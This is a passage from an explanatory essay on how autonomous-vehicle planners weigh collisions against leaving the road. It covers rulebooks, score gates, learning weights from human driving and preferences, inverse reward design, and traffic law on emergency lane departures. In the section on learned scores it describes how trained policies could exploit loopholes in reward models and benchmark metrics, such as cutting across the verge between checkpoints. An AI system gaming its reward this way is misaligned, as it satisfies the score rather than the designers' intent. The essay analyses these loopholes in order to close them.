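The weighted sum used the same 14 violation scores and learned its weights from other scenes in the dataset. Results for both it and the rulebook varied by more than two percentage points between test splits, so the comparison does not favour either. Two individual pairs are more informative. In one, the car hits either a pedestrian or a vehicle, and 29 of 34 people preferred hitting the vehicle. The rulebook ranked the pair the same way, while the learned weighted sum and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. In the other, the car either drifts slightly onto the wrong side of the road or passes far too close to a vehicle on its right. All 14 people preferred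 the drift. The rulebook ranked the close pass as better because the wrong-side rule ranks higher, and even a small violation of it outweighs any violation of a lower-ranked rule.

Disagreement among people explains only some of the rulebook's errors. On pairs where more than nine in ten annotators agreed, it still chose the drive that most annotators had not preferred 13 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for the random forest. These pairs account for about a quarter of the rulebook's errors, estimated from the number of pairs at each level of agreement. The rendering of the videos also did not always show clearly whether a crash had happened.

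In *ScenicRules*, a newer test on the same data, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 rules, sorted them into seven groups and ranked the groups instead of the individual rules. They mention a real case in which a scooter rider fell in front of a Waymo car and the car swerved into the next lane, which they interpret as collision avoidance taking priority over lane keeping. A weighted sum with a high collision penalty could have produced the same swerve, so we can't tell from the swerve which kind of objective the car had.

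Their rulebook agreed with the crowd on 80.9 per cent of pairs. Agreement fell by two points, with 69 verdicts changing, when the team counted the car as on the wrong side only if its centre was across the line, instead of any part of its body. Agreement rose to about 86 per cent when the team picked whichever order of groups fitted each scene, with safety always on top, so that figure is a best case. In one scene where several pedestrians walked up close to the car, the standard order favoured a lane change to keep more distance from them, but most people wanted the car to hold its course.

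### Rules that relax near an obstacle

If the right order of priorities depends on the scene, the objective can change with the scene too. German law generally forbids crossing a solid line but allows an exception when something blocks the lane. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024), Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues built 1,000 CARLA scenes, each with an object blocking an 80-metre route, and trained policies on 800 of them.

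The reward is a weighted sum in which some weights change near obstacles, although they call it a rulebook. The car loses points for a collision, and for every metre it drives outside its lane or off the road. When it approaches an obstacle, the lane and road penalties fall to a tenth of their normal size, while the collision penalty stays the same.

If we count only the road penalty, the car in the verge example normally loses 20 points by swerving across 20 metres of grass, and it swerves only if the crash penalty is above 105 points. With the switch on, it loses 2 points for the grass and swerves if the crash penalty is above 10.5. The switch therefore gives the designer two ratios, a strict one for open road and a lenient one for blocked lanes. It relaxes the penalty for crossing the road edge as much as the penalty for crossing the lane line, although a ditch and a solid line are very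 different obstacles to a detour.

The policies that steered and accelerated directly could not solve the scenes, and adding the switch made no clear difference. Performance improved greatly when the policy instead chose a whole path for a separate controller to follow. Adding the switch to that version improved it further, though it still did not finish every scene. Most of the remaining failures happened because the car returned to its own lane too early.

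In these tests, the simulator supplied the obstacles' positions to the reward function. On a real road, a perception system would have to decide when the exception applies. If it mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the penalty for leaving the road would needlessly fall to a tenth of its usual value.

### From 1.1 per cent to 1.0 per cent

Strict priority gives a sensible answer in the verge example because the difference in risk is large. Suppose instead that braking carries a 1.1 per cent chance of a crash and swerving carries a 1.0 per cent chance. With collisions ranked first, the car still drives onto the grass. It would do the same for a difference of a millionth, because road keeping counts only when the two risks are exactly equal, and estimated risks almost never are. Ranking collision risk above everything would also keep the car from ever setting off, because its crash risk is lowest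 when it stays parked.

Censi and colleagues avoid this because their rules score definite outcomes, such as the predicted speed at impact. The planner forecasts no collision for most plans, so they tie at zero and the lower rules decide between them. But these plans still carry a small chance of collision, and the lower rules have influence only because a cut-off somewhere in the system treats that chance as zero.

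Chang and colleagues grade finished drives by giving each ranked rule a weight, but these weights would not work for planning under risk. A rule with m rules below it has a weight of 2^m, so four ranked rules weigh 8, 4, 2 and 1, and breaking the first is worse than breaking the other three together. This works once a drive is over and each rule has been either kept or broken. For planning, suppose there are only two rules, with a weight of 2 for a collision and 1 for leaving the road. The expected penalty in the verge example is then 0.40 for braking and 1.02 for swerving, so the car brakes, even though the collision rule ranks higher.

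Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-priority rule when they fall below some threshold. For crash risk, a designer could apply the threshold either to the risk of a single plan or to the difference in risk between two plans.

A threshold on the level of risk means that the car treats every collision risk below, say, 2 per cent as zero. The car then stays on the road when leaving it would only cut the risk from 1.1 to 1.0 per cent. But it leaves the road to cut the risk from 2.1 to 1.9 per cent, and stays on the road when leaving would cut the risk from 1.9 to 0.1 per cent, which would prevent nine times as many crashes.

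A threshold on the difference ignores any gap smaller than, say, one percentage point. That removes the cliff but can make the preferences circular. Take three plans:

| Plan | Crash chance | Distance off the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0% | none |
| B | 2.2% | 0.5 m |
| C | 1.4% | 1 m |

A and B count as equally safe, so the car prefers A, which stays on the road. B and C also count as equally safe, so it prefers B to C. But C is 1.6 points safer than A, so it prefers C to A, which means that for each plan there is another the car prefers.

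When the car can only leave the road or stay on it, as in the verge example, a threshold on the difference is the same as the ratio of Wo to Wc. In choosing the threshold, the designer still has to decide how large a reduction in crash risk justifies driving onto the grass.

### Scores that multiply

The scores of nuPlan and NAVSIM, another benchmark built from recorded traffic, multiply their most important terms:

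score = collision gate × road gate × average of the other terms

The PDM score, which researchers use with nuPlan, has one gate for at-fault collisions and another for leaving the drivable area. Each gate is 1 when the car complies, but a violation can set it to 0, which makes the whole score 0. The lesser terms listed in *RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) are driving direction, time to collision, comfort and progress. Reddy, Barua and colleagues also trained a network on a modified version of the score to choose among a planner's candidate paths.

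Chang and colleagues object that nuPlan and NAVSIM combine their goals without explicit priorities. The gates do put avoiding collisions and staying on the road ahead of comfort and progress, which can't make up for failing a gate. But neither benchmark ranks the collision gate against the road gate.

This makes the car brake in the verge example, for the same reason that the reward of Selim and colleagues does. Let M be the average of the other terms, which is the same for both manoeuvres. Braking leaves both gates open four times out of five, so it scores 0.80M on average, while swerving always closes the road gate and scores 0.

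Suppose instead that the crash in the lane is certain. Every plan now either hits something or leaves the road, so every plan scores 0. A bump at walking pace gets the same score as a crash at full speed, and a wheel on the grass gets the same score as a car in a ditch. A planner that picks the highest score therefore has no basis for choosing the least harmful plan.

Partial values for a gate would act as weights and so restore a ranking. If the road gate fell to g instead of 0, swerving would score 0.99gM, and the car would swerve whenever g was above about 0.81. If a light collision set the collision gate to one half while any departure from the road still set the road gate to 0, the car would accept a light collision that was certain to happen in order to stay on the road.

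A later version of NAVSIM's score handles some of these cases by excusing violations that the human driver in the recording also committed. If that driver went onto the verge, leaving the road no longer sets the score to zero. Swerving then scores 0.99M against 0.80M for braking, so the car swerves. If the driver stayed in the lane, the car brakes. This prevents unreasonable zeros where roadworks or a map error put every driver off the mapped surface. However, it also excuses a policy whenever the human drove badly, and if the excuse covers the whole term, a car that ends up ten metres into a field benefits as much as one with a wheel over the kerb. The method also requires a recording, so a car on the road cannot use it to choose its next action.

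## Can the weights be learned from people?

With constraints, rankings and gates, a designer still has to choose a limit, an order or a partial score. Human drivers weigh staying on the road against avoiding a collision without stating the weights they use. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover those weights from recorded driving by looking for a reward that would explain it.

### Matching a driver's counts

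Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on a simulated highway. They say that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward for driving well. Their car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It can steer into any of three lanes or onto the verge on either side. Since it cannot brake, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid hitting another car.

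The method assumes that the driver's unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features. The highway had 15 of these: five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane, where a distance of zero means a collision. The score of a drive then depends only on how often each feature occurs:

score = w₁ × count₁ + w₂ × count₂ + … + w₁₅ × count₁₅

The algorithm repeats a short loop:

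1. Record the driver's counts, and those of an arbitrary starting policy.
2. Find the weights under which the driver outscores every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. Train a policy to score as well as possible under those weights, and record its counts.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when the margin falls below a small tolerance.

When the loop stops, some mixture of the policies has nearly the same counts as the driver, which limits how much worse the copy can score. Suppose the driver spends 2 per cent of the time off the road and none in collision, while the copy spends 3 per cent off the road and 1 per cent in collision. If the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, the two average scores per step differ by at most 0.01, whatever the weights are. The algorithm can therefore match the driver's score to within a known tolerance without recovering the driver's actual weights.

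One of the researchers demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. Three of them involved the verge:

| Style | Driver | In collision | In the right lane | On the right verge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoid collisions above all, prefer the right lane | person | 0% | 59.8% | 6.6% |
| | copy | 0.01% | 60.4% | 7.6% |
| keep to the right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | person | 0% | 70.6% | 29.1% |
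| | copy | 0% | 74.5% | 25.5% |
| drive on the verge, return to the road to hit cars | person | 6.0% | 29.1% | 70.6% |
| | copy | 5.7% | 26.7% | 73.3% |

Judged by eye, the copies reproduced all five styles. In the second style, the person spent about 35 of the 120 seconds on the verge, and the copy also left the road to get round cars.

A collision share of 0.01 per cent is within the tolerance, but it means one colliding step in 10,000, or roughly one every 25 kilometres at this speed. That is negligible under the guarantee because the guarantee caps the size of every weight, but it is far from negligible if a crash matters as much as 829,000 kilometres of progress.

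### Many weights, one drive

Abbeel and Ng also published the weights behind each copy, except those for nine of the distance features. Leaving those features out, the second style loses 0.085 points a step for moving from the right lane to the right verge and 0.106 for a collision. The road penalty is therefore about 0.80 times the collision penalty, compared with about 0.46 times for the first style.

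Both ratios fit the demonstrations, because on this highway a car that stays in its lane behind slower traffic is certain to hit it. Any ratio below 1 makes the car leave the road if the collision would last as long as the detour. In the verge example, however, swerving cuts the chance of a crash by only 19 percentage points, so both copies would brake. A ratio of 0.1 would fit the same two minutes of driving but make the car swerve. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward.

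Ordinary driving narrows the ratio even less. If a careful driver covers 1,000 kilometres without crashing or touching the verge, the two penalties add zero to the score for any values of Wc and Wo. Only a driver who has to choose between touching the verge and risking a crash reveals anything about the ratio. Someone who swerves to cut the crash risk by 19 percentage points, but brakes when swerving would cut it by 5, has a ratio between 0.05 and 0.19, assuming the driver judged both risks correctly in the second or so available.

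Such moments are rare. If they happen as often as police-reported crashes in America, there is one every 829,000 kilometres. Cornelisse and colleagues count about 52 days of driving in the training set of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a standard collection of recorded traffic. At that rate, and at an average speed of 50 kilometres an hour, the training set would have roughly a one-in-13 chance of containing even one example.

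The gap in the recordings affects driving skill as well as the weights. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares two versions of the same planner, each starting close to the road edge. The version trained by imitation steered too little and drifted off the road, while the version trained by self-play slowed down and returned to its lane. The paper attributes the difference to self-play often putting the car in such positions, which recordings of expert drivers rarely include. This is a single illustrated case, but the explanation is plausible.

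### Asking instead of watching

People can also say which of two drives they prefer, including drives they would never perform themselves. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) developed a method that assigns a probability to every possible set of weights and updates it after each answer. It constructs each new pair of drives so that the answer will rule out as much of the remaining range of weights as possible. In a simulated driving task, the method approached the desired reward faster than methods that chose their questions differently or did not construct new drives. The team also proved a limit on the number of rounds needed and tried the method with real people.

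The verge example shows why the choice of question matters. Suppose the ratio could be anywhere between 0 and 1. A useful first question is whether the car should brake, with a 50 per cent chance of a crash, or swerve, with no chance of one. If the person chooses to swerve, the ratio is below 0.5, and the next question can use 25 per cent. Seven consistent answers narrow the ratio to a range less than 0.01 wide.

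But the person choosing has to know the odds of a collision. A video either shows a crash or doesn't, and someone who prefers a clip of a car on the grass to a clip of a collision has shown only that the ratio of the road-keeping weight to the collision weight is below 1. No number of such comparisons would show whether the car should swerve when the risk of a collision is 20 per cent.

The number of questions also grows with the number of terms. An objective with eight terms has seven independent ratios, and placing each ratio in one of 16 bands takes at least 28 yes-or-no questions, even if every question is perfectly chosen and perfectly answered. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) call comparisons very inefficient because each answer is only a yes or a no. They therefore combine comparisons with demonstrations,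 even though good demonstrations are hard to get.

Another problem with demonstrations is that people may not want a car to drive as they do. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) found that users tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. Users preferred the style they believed was theirs, but they actually drove more aggressively. Weights inferred from such a person's driving would produce a car too aggressive for them. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) makes a similar argument for comparisons over demonstrations, and proposes adding a question about the features of the drives to each comparison.

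A preference for defensive driving doesn't settle the verge example, however. A defensive driver keeps away from other cars and from the edge of the road, and here the car can do only one of these. Even many answers from people don't guarantee sensible weights in rare cases. Helou and colleagues' learned weighted sum rated hitting a pedestrian as better than hitting a vehicle.

### Written weights as evidence

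A designer's own weights are also a kind of human data. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat them as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. The designer presumably chose weights that gave good driving on the training roads, and may never have thought about other roads. In symbols:

P(written weights | true weights) ∝ exp(β × S)

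Here S is the average score, under the true weights, of the driving that the written weights produce on the training roads. β measures how reliable the designer is. At β = 0 the written weights are random, and at a high β they are almost certainly the best available for those roads. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true weights, given the written weights.

Suppose a designer tunes a car on roads with walls on both sides, and sets the penalty for a collision to 100 and the penalty for leaving the road to 30. The true collision penalty is known to be 100, but the true road penalty is equally likely to be 5 or 30. The car has no verge to swerve onto, so it brakes whichever road penalty the designer chooses. Its driving on these roads therefore can't show whether 30 is wrong, and each value still has a 50 per cent probability.

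The robot would have learned more from roads with a usable verge. In the verge example, writing a penalty of 30 makes the car brake and writing 5 makes it swerve. If the true penalty is 30, braking costs 20 and swerving costs 31. If it is 5, braking still costs 20 but swerving costs only 6, so a designer who saw the car brake would probably have changed the weights. With β at 0.1, the designer writes 30 with a probability of 75 per cent if the true penalty is 30 and 20 per cent if it is 5. A written penalty of 30 therefore raises the probability that the true penalty is 30 from 50 to 79 per cent.

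When the car tuned between walls first meets a verge, it still has to act while uncertain. Averaging over the two candidates gives swerving a total penalty of 18.5 and braking 20, so the car swerves. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject averaging because it amounts to driving with the mean weight and ignores how uncertain that weight is. They plan for the worst plausible weights instead. Under those weights, swerving has a total penalty of 31, so the car brakes and accepts a one-in-five chance of a crash.

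They also point out that the result of worst-case planning depends on which baseline is scored as zero, which is a weakness. If braking is the baseline, swerving is either 14 points better or 11 points worse, so the car brakes to avoid the possible loss. If swerving is the baseline, braking is either 14 points worse or 11 points better, so the car swerves for the same reason. In their tests the best baseline was the robot's usual behaviour in training, which for this car would mean braking.

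Those tests used a grid world where the training map contained dirt and grass, and the test maps also contained 5 per cent lava. The designer's reward did not cover lava, so a robot that followed it literally could drive through lava. A robot that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted was much better at avoiding lava, even when lava had no label. Both robots did worse when they saw the terrain through a classifier that had categories only for dirt, grass and the target. The classifier could label lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot had to infer the designer's wishes from terrain already sorted into those three types, which was harder.

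On such a map, the robot could usually go round the lava, but a car with an obstacle ahead can avoid an unfamiliar verge only by risking a collision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, and they expect that asking the designer further questions will be key.

People have to be asked about the weights before the car is driving, when there is no time for questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes having the designer write separate weights for each training environment, then inferring the true weights from all of them together. The designer could write one set for a walled road and another for a road with a verge. The method assumes that the designer writes each set independently, which would be false if the designer started each set from a copy of the last.

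The designer also has to think of including the road with the verge. The tool in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* looks for environments where the written weights may cause high regret, which is the true score lost by following them. The regret is zero on the walled road, but a car that brakes on the road with a verge loses 14 points when the true road penalty is 5, so that road is worth showing to the designer. Robotics experts confirmed that the environments the tool found were edge cases that led to undesirable behaviour. But the tool will also miss the fault if every road it searches has walls, and He and Dragan list supplying it with realistic environments as an open problem.

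### Half an hour of human driving

Some recent work uses human data for driving style and leaves the weights to the designer. In their 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues give a car 1 point for reaching its goal and take away 1 for a collision and 1 for leaving the road. They first train a small network to copy 30 minutes of recorded driving. A second network then learns by self-play, over the equivalent of 63 years, with a penalty for departing from the copy:

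loss = self-play loss + 0.075 × departure from the copy

The copy on its own was a poor driver and finished only 37 per cent of its test drives without a failure. The final policies did far better. The team tested them on 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users replayed recorded movements:

| | No human data | 30 minutes | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
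| At-fault collision | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Reached the goal without a failure | 96.7% | 96.8% | 97.6% |

Using half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, but the car left the road more than twice as often. The share of drives without a failure hardly changed. Whether the human data made this car better therefore depends on how bad leaving the road is relative to a collision, a ratio the data was not used to set. If all collisions count, the 30-minute policy is better only if leaving the road is less than about 0.9 times as bad as a collision. If only at-fault collisions count, it is better if leaving the road is less than 1.75 times as bad.

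Collisions were also less severe with human data. The worst one changed the car's speed by 7.4 metres per second, compared with 14.8 without human data. The study also reports that the share of collisions above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the shares don't match the 213 and 62 collisions listed beside them. No whole number of collisions out of 62 gives 2.0 per cent.

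The team does not explain the rise in off-road driving, but the policy may have picked up some of it by staying close to human driving. When the team replayed the human drives in the simulator, 0.8 per cent of them crossed a mapped road edge, possibly because people sometimes clip a kerb and maps are sometimes wrong. The figure was 1.2 per cent when the replay used the coarser set of movements available to the policy.

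Adding human data most clearly improved the cars' pace. Cars trained by self-play alone rushed to their goals in 38 steps on average, while those also trained with human data took 64. The average distance ahead of or behind the recorded driver fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres. In the team's videos, the cars trained with human data also appeared to keep longer gaps and yield more at junctions, although the reward has no term for either.

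### Learned scores and their loopholes

Another approach is to train a network to score driving and use its scores as the reward. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a network at the carmaker Xiaomi in *DriveReward*. It takes a front-camera image and a proposed path, and scores the path for collisions, drivable area, progress, legality and other qualities. They aimed to score driving without the detailed object and map labels that a formula needs.

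The network learned from automated scores rather than human ratings. Most came from NAVSIM's rules, and a larger vision-language model scored legality: 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise. As described, the scale makes no exception for a car that crosses the line to get around an obstacle. The network thus learns to apply weights that somebody has already written. Recorded driving contained too few failures to learn from, so the team added paths from planners and from a bank of other recorded movements.

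On 5,000 test samples, the judge was right about collisions 80.6 per cent of the time and about the drivable area 81.2 per cent of the time. Even so, three planners trained on its judgments raised their drivable-area scores by 0.6 to 1.5 points out of 100 and their collision scores by 0 to 1 point. Random errors in a judge tend to cancel out over many drives, but a planner can learn to exploit consistent errors.

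Scores from real people have loopholes as well. One Waymo benchmark includes up to three alternative paths for each scene, graded by human raters, and a plan scores well if it lies close to a highly graded path. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, identify two ways in which a policy could exploit this score during training:

- The score checks the plan only at 3 and 5 seconds. A car could cut across the verge at 4 seconds and lose nothing if it was back in place a second later.
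- Only the best match among the raters' paths counts, so a policy can fit itself to whichever highly graded path is easiest to hit in the training scenes.

Their training score checks the plan at every second from 1 to 5. It also replaces the best match with an average over all the raters' paths:

score = Σ share × grade × closeness

Each path's share is proportional to exp(τ × grade), where τ is a constant, so the policy cannot change the shares by moving the car.

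The average may create a new loophole. Suppose the raters grade braking in the lane and swerving onto the verge at 8 each, and the two paths are so far apart that a plan following one gets no credit for closeness to the other. Following either path then scores 4. A plan halfway between them scores more than 4 if its closeness to each is above one half, even though it might put two wheels on the grass and still hit the obstacle. Lu, Huang and colleagues do not report such behaviour, and whether it could raise the score depends on how fast closeness falls with distance.

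Under the benchmark's original formula, their policy's score rose from 7.7 to 8.2 on the 100 held-out sequences and from 7.4 to 8.6 on all 438, which include the 338 used for training. If every sequence counts equally, the gain on the training sequences was almost three times the gain on the held-out ones. So part of the improvement seems to come from fitting particular scenes and their raters, even with the repaired score.

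Human data is most useful for what people do all the time, such as choosing a speed, keeping a gap or giving way, which designers have found hard to write as formulas. It contains too few choices between crashing and driving onto the verge to determine the ratio of Wo to Wc. A designer can ask people about that choice directly, with the odds stated, but most of them will never have faced it, and the designer still has to decide whose answers to use.

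## When does the law let a car leave its lane to avoid a crash?

Legislatures and courts have already decided many cases in which a driver had to choose between obeying a road rule and avoiding a crash. Their decisions carry more authority than the answers of any panel a company might survey, but they rarely include a number that a designer could use as a weight in the car's objective. Some legal standards can be written as constraints. Others only give a court a way to judge the driving afterwards, so a designer can use them to test a finished car but not to choose its weights.

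### The double centre line

California's *Vehicle Code section 21460*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires that a driver on a road with double yellow lines "shall not drive to the left of the lines" except as the section permits. A driver may cross to overtake if the line on their own side is broken. *Vehicle Code 21460 VC*, a guide by the law firm Cron, Israels & Stark, lists other exceptions for left turns at junctions, turns out of driveways and U-turns. None of these exceptions covers an obstacle in the lane or an imminent crash.

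Britain's rule on double white lines lists more exceptions than California's. Under the Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016, a driver may cross the solid line, if this is safe and necessary, to pass a stationary vehicle or avoid an accident, among other reasons. The regulations therefore allow a driver to swerve over the line to miss a fallen cyclist, while a driver in California has to rely on law outside the section to do the same.

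No pair of fixed weights reproduces either rule, because weights let the car cross a line for any large enough gain, while the law depends more on the reason for crossing. Suppose the penalty Wo applies to crossing a centre line as well as to driving onto the verge, and the car loses 0.1 points for every second it stands still. With Wc at 100, the car swerves in the verge example only if Wo is below 19. But at any value below 19, it will also cross a clear double yellow line to get past a van that would hold it up for 190 seconds, which the Californian section does not allow. If both penalties are multiplied by ten, the car will still cross to avoid a wait of about half an hour.

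Written exceptions are the easiest part of traffic law to program, because a designer can make the line a hard constraint and lift it whenever a listed exception applies. For the British list, someone still has to define "safe" and "necessary" in terms a computer can apply.

### Defences outside the traffic code

The rest of the law on emergencies is scattered across court rulings and jury instructions. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) set out to collect it for American designers in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*. Ford engineers wrote the paper with J. Christian Gerdes of Stanford, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper on treating collisions as a constraint.

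Their main legal support is the necessity defence. A driver who relies on it admits breaking the rule but argues that there was no reasonable alternative. In a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody could reasonably be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". The conditions vary from state to state. Florida's jury instructions list six, condensed here to five and applied to the verge example:

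| Florida's condition | In the verge example |
|---|---|
| the driver reasonably believed there was an emergency and did not intentionally cause it | met, if the obstacle appeared without warning |
| it threatened significant harm to a person | met for a pedestrian or a fallen tree, but not for an empty cardboard box |
| the harm was real and imminent | the crash is moments away but only 20 per cent likely |
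| breaking the rule was the only reasonable way to avoid it | braking would avoid the crash four times in five |
| the harm avoided outweighs the harm caused | met, since nobody is on the verge |

The last condition of the necessity defence resembles a comparison of weights, but it includes no number and matters only if the driver meets the other conditions. A judge or jury applies all the conditions after the event. The defence is therefore a test rather than a set of weights, and two of its conditions do not settle the verge example.

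*Killing by Autonomous Vehicles and the Legal Doctrine of Necessity* (Santoni de Sio, 2017) uses the necessity doctrine as a starting point for programming cars to handle unavoidable accidents. One difficulty is that a court may excuse a driver because he was frightened and had a second to react, and that excuse may not apply to a designer who makes the same choice months earlier for every car in the fleet.

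Besides following the traffic code, drivers have a general duty to use reasonable care. Under California's civil jury instructions, this can include swerving as well as braking, if swerving would be a reasonable way to avoid the collision. Always braking in the lane could therefore be negligent, even if it never breaks a lane rule. Reasonable care is a separate test, but it is a reason against a road penalty so high that the car never swerves.

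Courts sometimes turn a vague standard into something close to a constraint. The Uniform Vehicle Code, which American states adapt, requires drivers to stay "as nearly as practicable entirely within a single lane". Texas law has nearly the same wording. In *Leming v. Texas* (2016), the state's highest criminal court explained that drivers may leave the lane to some degree when it is prudent to do so to avoid an unexpected fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from a bike lane. A designer can write both exceptions into a planner. D'Amato and colleagues think it is safe to assume that the exceptions extend to pedestrians and other fallen objects.

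Such rulings are rare because few traffic violations reach an appeal court, and each ruling is binding only in its own state. Courts can also decide the opposite, as when a Florida court held that parking more than 12 inches from the kerb was enough to justify a police stop.

### The Exceptional Driving Principles

From this material, D'Amato and colleagues derive a ranking:

1. Keep the duty of care owed to every road user, and never breach one person's to resolve a conflict with another.
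2. Avoid an imminent collision, breaking a traffic rule if necessary.
3. Otherwise, follow every explicit traffic rule.
4. Where a rule leaves room for judgement, choose manoeuvres that keep traffic moving without unreasonable risk.

Under the second principle, the car may break a rule only if no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision, it predicts greater harm from obeying, and it breaches no duty to anyone else. "Harm" here means a collision of any severity, so the planner never has to compare injuries.

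To make the duty of care programmable, they define a minimum gap that the car owes to each other road user. It depends on speed, the grip of the road and whether the other party is, say, a pedestrian or a truck. A collision counts as imminent when the planner predicts that something will touch the car, or come within a small buffer that allows for sensor error. The planner then works down a list and stops at the first step that some manoeuvre satisfies:

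1. Avoid the collision, obey the traffic code and keep the minimum gap to everyone.
2. Avoid the collision and obey the code, but let the gap to the hazard itself shrink.
3. Avoid the collision by breaking the code, keep the gap to everyone else, and finish either back within the code or safely stopped.
4. Brake and steer as hard as possible to soften the collision, again keeping the gap to everyone else.

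D'Amato and colleagues illustrate this with a pedestrian who steps out on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. Even if the car brakes fully in its lane, it would still hit the pedestrian. If the oncoming lane is empty, the third step applies and the car crosses the line. If a vehicle is coming, the car has to stay in its lane and brake, even though it will hit the pedestrian.

This design puts its constraints in a fixed order and needs no weights, but it does need a cut-off for how likely a collision must be before the planner predicts one. In the verge example, with a cut-off of 10 per cent, the planner predicts a collision if the car brakes but not if it swerves, so the car swerves. With a cut-off of 50 per cent, the planner predicts no collision either way, so the car is not allowed to break the lane rule and it brakes. Neither the principles nor American law sets the cut-off.

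The protection for third parties also covers near misses, since driving too close to an oncoming vehicle breaches the duty of care even if the two never touch. Suppose the minimum gap is one metre, and swerving around the pedestrian would leave 80 centimetres between the car and an oncoming vehicle. Under the principles, the car stays in its lane and hits the pedestrian, although the swerve would have hurt nobody. D'Amato and colleagues warn in general terms that an overly cautious gap can rule out evasive manoeuvres that would have worked, and they want it set at the legal minimum instead of the larger distances used in some industry safety models.

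The principles go further than the necessity defence when the driver created the danger. That driver may be unable to plead necessity, but D'Amato and colleagues want the car to avoid the collision anyway and leave the question of fault for later. This seems right, since a pedestrian in the road is no less at risk when the car's own speeding caused the danger.

In *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), a Stanford HAI interview about the work, Gerdes is more confident. He says a car that crosses a double yellow line to avoid a cyclist, with no oncoming traffic, may have violated the traffic code but has not broken the law. But by his own group's account, a judge or jury would decide whether it had broken the law.

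### Should cars break the rules that people break?

The case is easy when the oncoming lane is empty and a crash is imminent. Disagreement is harder to resolve over rules that people break for convenience. In 2016, Gerdes and Thornton treated most traffic laws as penalty terms in the car's objective. In 2022, Gerdes and his co-authors called it tempting to treat the traffic code as one consideration among several, but rejected the idea because it ignores the guidance in the rest of the law.

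Under the newer principles, whether a car may pass a double-parked van depends on the wording of the state's rule. If the code lets drivers cross the line to avoid an obstruction, the planner may treat the van as one and go round it when this is reasonably safe. If the rule has no such exception, the car waits. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance may leave cars less mobile than human drivers, but they want developers to take bad rules to the regulator rather than choose for themselves which laws to follow.

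Others in the industry prefer what Gerdes calls naturalistic driving, in which the car drives as people do and speeds when they speed. One argument for this is that other drivers can more easily anticipate a car that behaves like those around it. MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018), a post from a University of Michigan law review, applies this argument to a consultation by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, and its Scottish counterpart. The two bodies asked whether an automated car should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians.

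For speeding, the post describes a tolerance of 10 per cent of the limit plus 2 miles per hour, modelled on police practice. A car could then do 35 in a 30 zone and 79 on a motorway with a limit of 70. A designer could use this directly as a constraint, since it is just a higher limit.

Gerdes objects that speeding has no legal basis, whoever does it. Police who ignore a driver doing 34 miles per hour in a 30 zone are choosing not to punish an offence. D'Amato and colleagues add that when cars follow the traffic code strictly, lawmakers can change how they drive by changing the code, which gives them more control over automated traffic than they have over people. Lawmakers would lose that control if the cars imitated human drivers. The objection is much weaker if a legislature writes the tolerance into law, because the car would then be obeying a rule.

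Lawmakers can solve the problem of the van in the same way. Britain's exception for stationary vehicles takes only a few words, and it lets a car go around one without breaking the law. Until a legislature adds such an exception, a fleet of cars that strictly follow the law could hold up a lot of traffic.

The Commission's other two questions have different answers under the Exceptional Driving Principles. Edging through pedestrians gets the car moving but prevents no collision, so the permission to break rules in an emergency does not cover it. Mounting the pavement could qualify if it were the only way to avoid a crash and the car kept its distance from everyone on it. That would change if a parked van hid part of the pavement. D'Amato and colleagues point out that a car moving into an area it cannot see cannot judge the harm it might cause, and a court may find the manoeuvre negligent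 instead of necessary.

### Germany's duty to stop

According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a driverless car to comply with traffic rules by itself. If "travel can be continued only by violating road traffic law", the car must put itself into a minimal-risk state. Under the definition in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the car can enter this state by itself or on outside instruction. In practice, it stops in the safest place it can find and switches on its hazard lights.

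A designer can program this duty as a hard constraint, with stopping as the fallback. When the car has time to stop, the statute requires it to, so the designer needs no slack penalties to decide which constraint to break. A typical case is a car stuck behind an obstacle beside a solid centre line. Bogdoll and colleagues assumed that German drivers may cross the line there, but the road traffic regulations forbid driving over it even partly and list no exception for a blocked lane.

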